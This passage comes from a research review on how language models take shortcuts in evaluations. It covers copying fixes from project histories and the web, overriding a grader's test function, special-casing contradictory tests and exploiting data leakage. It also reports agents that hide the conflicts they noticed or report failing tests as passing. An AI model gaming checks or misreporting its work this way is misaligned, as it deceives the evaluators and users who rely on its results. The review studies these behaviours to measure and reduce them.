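These shortcuts were closed only by instructions in the prompt. The strictest of the four prompts told the model to state its planned derivation in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. A panel of language models then judged whether each answer used a shortcut.

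Under this prompt, the share of answers with a shortcut fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the shortcut share includes wrong answers as well as right ones. The table lists shortcuts in right and wrong answers separately.

| Share of all 1,008 answers | Ordinary prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with no shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
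| Correct, with a shortcut | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| Wrong, with a shortcut | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| Declined to answer | 0% | 22.5% |

Most of the shortcuts had led to wrong answers. Of the 8.2-point fall in accuracy, 4.8 points came from correct answers that had used a shortcut and 3.4 from correct answers that had not.

When the prompt ruled shortcuts out, the share of honest correct answers fell slightly. Ren and colleagues argue that it would have risen if the models had been able to derive the shortcut answers properly. However, the prompt also discouraged honest work. In physics, where few correct answers had used a shortcut, the share of honest correct answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. Losses like these could obscure some cases where a model replaced a shortcut with an honest solution.

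Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for nearly all of the overall loss of honest answers. Its share fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while the other two models lost about one point or less. Under a milder prompt that simply listed the forbidden shortcuts, Opus 4.7's honest correct answers rose to 44.3%, which made up for about half of the correct shortcut answers it had lost. That increase is only about ten answers, so it could be due to chance. Gemini's share did not change under the milder prompt, and GPT-5.2's fell.

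Honest correct answers also rose on some of the competition problems, which are easier than the exam questions. In mathematics, the share rose from 51.9% to 56.2% under one prompt. In chemistry, it rose from 52.4% to 64.3% under two other prompts, but that is a difference of five answers out of 42. These are the best results from several combinations of prompt and subject, so they probably overstate the effect.

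The judges are another weak point. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered sound. If the stricter prompts led models to disguise shortcuts as derivations, some of the answers counted as honest relied on shortcuts.

### Training with and without a loophole

In one training experiment, a small model learned to take a shortcut even in answers that were correct. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. In one version, the model could replace the real tests by defining a function with the same name as the grader's test function. The other version did not have this loophole.

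After training with the loophole, the model passed only by replacing the tests in about 79% of its answers to new problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its program would have passed the real ones. The model trained without the loophole almost never replaced the tests.

The 14% of answers that contain both the shortcut and a correct solution are unusual evidence because they need no rerun. About 15% of the answers that tried the shortcut didn't need it. But the model couldn't run its code before answering, so it couldn't know which programs were correct, and replacing the tests protected it against failure in every case.

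This 15% shouldn't be compared with the 68% and 74% from SWE-Bench Pro. The model was weak, solving only about 12% of these problems before training. Training also reinforced the shortcut, and towards the end of some runs, correct answers that also tried the shortcut were replaced by answers that relied on it completely. The model trained without the loophole also isn't a clean baseline for the one trained with it, because the two learned different things.

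*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two released models that share a base but had different later training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9% of tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6%. Their success rates were much closer, at 81.2% and 77.8%, so a large difference in ability probably doesn't explain the gap, although the success rates may include some exploits. The two training procedures differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

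Developers can mistake a shortcut learned in training for progress. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe how a model in training at their company, Poolside, improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump. The model had learned to find the fixes in the projects' histories. After Poolside removed them, its agents looked for the fixes on GitHub and elsewhere on the web.

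### The results side by side

| Comparison | Shortcut use in the open condition | Score, open → clean | Re-solve rate | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, unnamed model | 351 copied passes | Not reported | 68% | No control, and some tasks were still faulty |
| Dan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 32 of 642 runs contacted code hosts | Open score not reported → 99.4% | Not known; solved at least 88% of the 32 tasks | Contact doesn't prove copying |
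| SWE-Bench Pro Verified, one model | Not reported | 186 passes lost, 15 gained | Not known | Number of copied passes missing |
| Jain, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% of passes | 87.1% → 73.0% | About 74%, implied | Relies on total scores and an automated audit |
| Jain, Composer 2.5 | Not reported | 74.7% → 54.0% | At most 72%, implied | No audit of the open runs |
| Jain, Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Fell by under 1 point | Not known | No audit of the open runs |
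| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 models | 6.5% of runs | 83.2% → 82.8% | Not known | Doesn't say how many exploits passed |
| Ren and colleagues, three models | 22.3% of answers | 41.5% → 33.3% | No overall sign of honest replacements | The prompt also discouraged honest answers |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with a loophole | About 93% of answers, including attempts that weren't needed | Not comparable | Not measured; 15% of attempts came with a correct solution | Small model trained to take the shortcut |

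### Why the results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how hard the tasks were. Opus 5 solves almost every task in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, so it could probably have solved the ones where it looked for a fix. On the science problems, the three models gave honest correct answers only about a third of the time even before the researchers forbade shortcuts.

How much a model's score drops when a shortcut is closed also depends on the type of shortcut. A copied fix almost always passes, so every copied fix that the model can't replace with its own lowers its clean score. Other shortcuts often fail, so closing them may lower the score only slightly. In Roth and colleagues' text games, reading the hidden solution file consistently raised a model's win rate, but the planted bugs in the rules helped in some games and made little difference in others.

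The 68% also comes from a single rerun, so it can be interpreted in different ways. The unnamed model might have had a 68% chance of solving each of the 351 tasks, so that five attempts would solve nearly all of them, or it might have been certain to solve 68% of the tasks and unable to solve the rest, so that more attempts would add nothing. As a rough guide, GLM-5.3 solved about 614 of the repaired tasks in one scaffold and solved all but 15 of those again in another. If the unnamed model was that consistent, chance explains little of its 32% loss. But it may have been less consistent, because GLM-5.3 had the benefit of repaired tasks and the copied tasks may have been harder than average.

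Closing a channel can also remove help that an honest programmer would use. Adams and colleagues hesitated to block GitHub because agents have good reasons to read the source code of a project's dependencies. In one graphics task, an agent found a well-known program for a similar problem on its author's website, and the researchers did not consider this clear cheating. If Cursor's strict harness removed such resources, part of the 14-point fall came from harder working conditions, and Opus 4.8 could have solved more than 74% of the tasks with legitimate help.

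Models may also spend part of a clean run looking for a shortcut that no longer exists. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models with the network blocked and the later project history removed. Nearly all of them still searched for the fix, mostly on the hardest problems and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Such searches waste little of the run if the agent had already run out of ideas.

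## Whether the shortcut was taken for want of an honest solution

A model's honest solve rate is only partial evidence of why it took a shortcut. If the model could have solved the task honestly, inability can't be the whole reason. It may have taken the shortcut because that took less work, because the instructions didn't clearly forbid it, or because it predicted that an honest attempt would probably fail. If the model couldn't have solved the task, it could still have submitted its best honest attempt and failed, or reported the problem.

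### Shortcuts on solvable tasks

Reruns on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that, without copying, models could have solved roughly 70% of the tasks on which they copied a fix. Labeling these shortcuts "disregard" doesn't explain why the models took them. The reason matters because clearer instructions might stop a model that misread the rules, but not one that knowingly broke them.

The price of the honest solution is the easiest of the other reasons to test. In a short research project, Gerson and Aditya had agents play tic-tac-toe on a six-by-six board against an opponent they couldn't beat without help. The agents could cheat by tampering with the game or legitimately buy a hint that gave the best next move. A win earned 10 points and a loss deducted 1. The price of a hint varied between experiments, with 20 runs at each price.

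When hints were cheap, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly bought them, but they cheated more as the price rose. At 11 points they almost never bought one, since winning with a single hint would leave them on −1, the same as losing. The results in chess were similar. A hint was just as useful at every price, so lacking an honest way to win can't be the only reason these models cheated. But the prompt asked for the highest possible score, and a more expensive hint lowered the score they could get honestly. Less capable models, including o3-mini, often bought the hint even when it gained them nothing.

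Doubt is harder to separate from real difficulty. Gerson and Aditya found that models cheated more after they had tried to win and failed, but telling them the task was hard didn't always have this effect. The models' doubt was justified, though, because they couldn't win without a hint. An evaluator could look for unjustified doubt by asking the model to predict its chance of success before each open run and comparing the prediction with its honest solve rate. Doubt would be a good explanation if the model took shortcuts mainly on tasks where it predicted failure but usually succeeded in clean runs.

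### Optional shortcuts and a rule against them

Unclear rules are the third possibility, and Prasad and colleagues tested the effect of adding a rule. Two of the three data-modelling tasks in their benchmark, BAITBENCH, can be done honestly. In the first, an agent must predict a number from 50 features in each row of data. Each row also belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. The agent can take a shortcut by averaging an entity's known values instead of learning from the features. This does well on the public test but fails on a hidden test with new entities. The second task has a similar shortcut, copying values from near-identical rows.

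Two language models judged each run of seven agents, and in 57.1% of their judgements they found that the agent had taken a shortcut. On the two tasks with an honest method, the share was 77.5%. In half of the runs, the prompt included a rule against relying on leakage, duplicates or entity overlap. The rule lowered the overall rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.5), from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Most of the other agents showed no significant change.

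Without the rule, these shortcuts are weak evidence of disregard. The stated goal was the lowest possible error, and the instructions put the test answers off limits but didn't mention repeated entities. Averaging a customer's past values is a sensible method if the finished model will serve the same customers. An honest method exists, but it scores much worse. In the entity task, the features alone can explain at most 40% of the variation in the target, compared with 80% for the features and the entity together.

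Most agents showed some awareness of the problem. Prasad and colleagues had another language model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges had flagged, and it found some awareness in 92.4% of them. That figure combines three kinds of comment:

- In 42.7% of the runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method.
- In 33.0%, the agent discussed only general concerns about overfitting, which means fitting the available data too closely to work on new data.
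- In 16.6%, the agent described its approach as invalid or questionable.

An agent can know that its method exploits repeated entities without thinking that this is wrong, so the last group is the best evidence that agents recognised a violation. The added rule made such comments more common even where it didn't change the outcome. Among matched runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, the share that questioned the approach rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5% with it. The agents in that 26.5% submitted the result despite the rule and their own doubts.

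### Why the no-signal task is hard to interpret

BAITBENCH's third task has no honest way to get a good score, because the features are random numbers and the labels are coin flips. No method can be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. The judges found shortcuts much less often here, in 16.3% of judgements, but that doesn't necessarily mean the agents behaved better.

A score above 50% can come from following the instructions, which told agents to try many ideas and keep those that improved the public score. In the smallest version, the public test has only 20 rows, so the best of 20 unrelated models will score about 70% on average by luck. The judges' prompt counts a misleading score as reward hacking even if it came from ordinary optimisation, so a judge can flag an agent that did nothing forbidden.

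The judges could also miss real violations. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models, which the instructions prohibited, but the judges were not supposed to count this as reward hacking unless it affected the submission. One judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other 21.0%. They differed on how much of a high score they would attribute to luck. All 41 cases on which they agreed depended on evidence of how the agent worked, because the submitted code alone didn't reveal an exploit. The rate on this task therefore mixes luck, poor statistical practice and deliberate cheating.

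### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is the limiting case, because its tasks are designed so that the honest pass rate is zero. It takes programming tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter coding problems, and uses a language model to change the tests so that they contradict the instructions. In a "one-off" task, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a function should find two numbers that meet a condition, but the test requires three. In a "conflicting" task, the tests require two incompatible results. An agent that passes either kind must have departed from the instructions.

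The *ImpossibleBench* team discarded any change to the SWE-bench tasks that still let the original fix or an empty patch pass. They had no such check for LiveCodeBench, which lacks standard solutions.

An honest pass is impossible on the altered problems, but an agent may still be able to write the program that the instructions describe. In *Truthgate*, which used the LiveCodeBench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 problems with their original tests. When it took shortcuts on the altered versions, it probably knew how to write the correct programs but could get no credit for them.

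*ImpossibleBench* reports that GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 took shortcuts on most of the SWE-bench tasks even though the instructions told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to write code just to satisfy them.

The scaffold made stopping difficult, though, because it required a fixed number of turns and kept returning failed submissions to the agent. In another version, the agent could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. With this option, GPT-5's shortcut rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The tasks were just as impossible in both versions, so infeasibility alone doesn't explain the higher rates without the option.

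The prompt's wording also had a large effect. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts more than 85% of the time when prompted to pass all the tests without modifying them. The strict instructions cut this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

Some agents may not have realised that they were breaking the instructions. In one task, an agent had to replace outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required an old name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to satisfy the test and said this preserved compatibility with older programs. *ImpossibleBench* leaves open whether this was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding.

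### The October 2026 pressure study

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used simpler tasks on which the contradiction was easier to notice. They wrote 20 small Python problems, such as checking for palindromes, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The instructions said to follow the specification, that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and not to edit the test file, but didn't say which requirement took priority.

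Each model attempted every task six times, once under each combination of pressure (none, repeated failure or a threat of shutdown) with or without a notice that a human would review its changes. Ozer and Nti counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the contradictory test. They added the last two models in the table after the planned experiment.

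| Model | Cheated, out of 120 episodes | Explained the conflict clearly, among cheating episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |

The two Claude models cheated in none of the 240 episodes and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. An impossible task therefore doesn't force a model to take a shortcut, even when the instructions conflict.

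GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct in the coding tasks didn't match its answers to hypothetical questions. Earlier in the study, it chose the honest option in all 200 workplace dilemmas, where the shortcuts included marking a failing test as skipped. But the dilemmas presented the honest option and the shortcut side by side, while in the coding tasks the agent had to decide which instruction mattered more. Part of the gap may be because the choice was clearer in the dilemmas.

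A further experiment supports this explanation. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority, and that it was acceptable to leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, which is what they should do. No model cheated in 280 episodes. The five models that cheated under the original instructions had done so in 88% of the matching episodes. The new instructions settled the priority and also gave the agents an acceptable way to fail, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Ozer and Nti added the experiment after seeing the main results and treat it as exploratory.

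Misunderstanding still doesn't fully explain the cheating. Two language models reviewed the 467 episodes in which an agent cheated, and both found that the agent had recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 454 of them. The agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 142. In one task, a test required 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. In one episode, a summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described a possible trick that "feels like cheating", but the model's report called the wrong value a "calibration expectation". Kimi K3 usually explained what it had done and asked for the test to be corrected. An agent that discloses a shortcut may have chosen honestly between conflicting instructions. That is harder to believe of an agent that recognises the conflict but leaves it out of its report.

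The Claude result also depends on the setup. In *Truthgate*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took shortcuts on 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%). Those problems were harder than the ones in the pressure study, and the run ended as soon as a submission passed, without asking for a report. Sonnet didn't mention the shortcut in any of its 47 cheating runs until asked for a final report, and then it always did. The chance to explain a problem in a report may have made it easier for Sonnet to fail openly in the pressure study, but neither experiment tested this.

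Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced Sonnet's shortcuts in *Truthgate* from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. Adding "This session is recorded" instead reduced them to 6, although that sentence contains no rule about what is allowed. Unclear rules are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the notice led the model to apply a rule it had already learned. The rule in BAITBENCH had a much smaller effect, perhaps because code written for one test is easy to recognise, while an agent has to judge whether a statistical method relies on leakage.

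### Early shortcuts and failing runs

If models take shortcuts because honest work has failed, shortcuts should follow a series of failures. *Truthgate* tested this on the one-off tasks by comparing 55 runs with a shortcut to 305 without. The median shortcut came on the fourth turn of a possible 30. In 16 of the 55 runs, the agent wrote the shortcut into its first program, before running any test. In the other 39, the shortcut came after at least one failed test run.

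The number of consecutive failures didn't predict which runs would contain a shortcut. The AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates two groups, was 0.517 (95% interval 0.407 to 0.621), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Truthgate* treats the analysis as exploratory because the researcher planned it after collecting the data. A second set of runs gave 0.634, but its interval also included 0.5.

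An early shortcut on these tasks doesn't show that the model passed up an honest way to succeed, because it may have read the tests before writing any code and seen that no correct program would pass. But it could have reported the contradiction at that point instead.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked their "going badly" signal on an impossible SWE-bench task. Over the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B cheated, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall strength of the model's internal activity at the layer they measured. It barely rose in runs without cheating, and the size of the rise separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77. The model did not cheat at a fixed threshold, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs typically cheated.

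The team then directly reduced the signal by a moderate amount, and the model's cheating rate on one task fell from its usual 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. The task was impossible in every run, so the drop is further evidence that infeasibility wasn't the whole cause of the cheating.

These changes were about ten times as large as the natural rise, so natural variation in the signal probably explains only part of the cheating. Reducing the signal even more eliminated cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then reported failing tests as passing. A lower cheating rate can therefore mean that the model no longer detects its failures.

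The relationship differed between models. In Gemma-4-31B, the signal rose less on impossible coding tasks and did not rise on a business assignment where the model could copy a competitor's work. The model usually opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, and changing the signal did not affect how often it did so. The instructions were unclear about whether this was allowed, and the model's reasoning did not clearly show that it considered the file off limits. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal did not distinguish shortcuts from honest failures, but reducing it still lowered the cheating rate on solvable programming problems from 18.7% to 4.0%.

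The results from *Truthgate* and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues can both be right. In *Truthgate*, 47 of the 55 shortcuts came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which was working on single functions and could find the contradiction by reading one file. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested Qwen on a large software project, where it might take many attempts to discover that the tests couldn't pass. A model that sees the problem at once won't fail many times in a row first, so the number of consecutive failures can't predict much.

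The two studies also measured different things. One counted failed tests, which leaves out how the model interprets them, and the other measured an internal signal, which levelled off after about ten reported failures. The signal could rise when a model reads a contradictory test, before it runs anything, but this is a guess because nobody has reported measuring the signal in Sonnet. Recording both measures for one model on short and long tasks would show whether the difference comes from the model or the task.

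Gerson and Aditya also found that an early action can affect what a model does later, even if it hasn't yet failed in the game itself. They restarted four of o3's tic-tac-toe runs many times from different points. After o3 tried to read the opponent's code, it was more likely to cheat later, even though the attempt failed and gave it no useful information. When it went straight to a practice game, it was more likely to buy a hint. GPT-5 didn't show the same effect, so the effect may be particular to o3.

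### What each combination supports

To interpret a shortcut, an evaluator needs to know whether the model could have solved the task without it and whether the rule against it was clear. Clean runs test the model's ability. To judge the rule's clarity, the evaluator should check whether the instructions prohibit the shortcut, specify which requirement takes priority, and give the model an acceptable way to fail.

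| Could the model solve the task? | Was the rule clear? | What a shortcut supports | Closest published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strongest evidence of disregard. Infeasibility and unclear rules are not full explanations, but the model may have doubted its ability or preferred a cheaper method. | Prasad and colleagues, the two tasks with an honest method and the added rule, although honest work scored lower |
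| Yes | No | Infeasibility is not a full explanation. The model may have chosen the cheaper of two methods it thought were allowed, so the evaluator should clarify the rule and rerun. | Prasad and colleagues, the same two tasks without the rule |
| No | Yes | Infeasibility explains why honest work earned no credit, but not why the model broke the rule instead of failing openly or reporting the problem. The shortcut doesn't show what the model would do on a task it could solve. | *ImpossibleBench* with strict instructions, although the scaffold made stopping difficult |
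| No | No | Weakest evidence of disregard. The model put passing ahead of another instruction. The evidence is stronger if it recognised the conflict and hid it. | Ozer and Nti, before they clarified the instructions |
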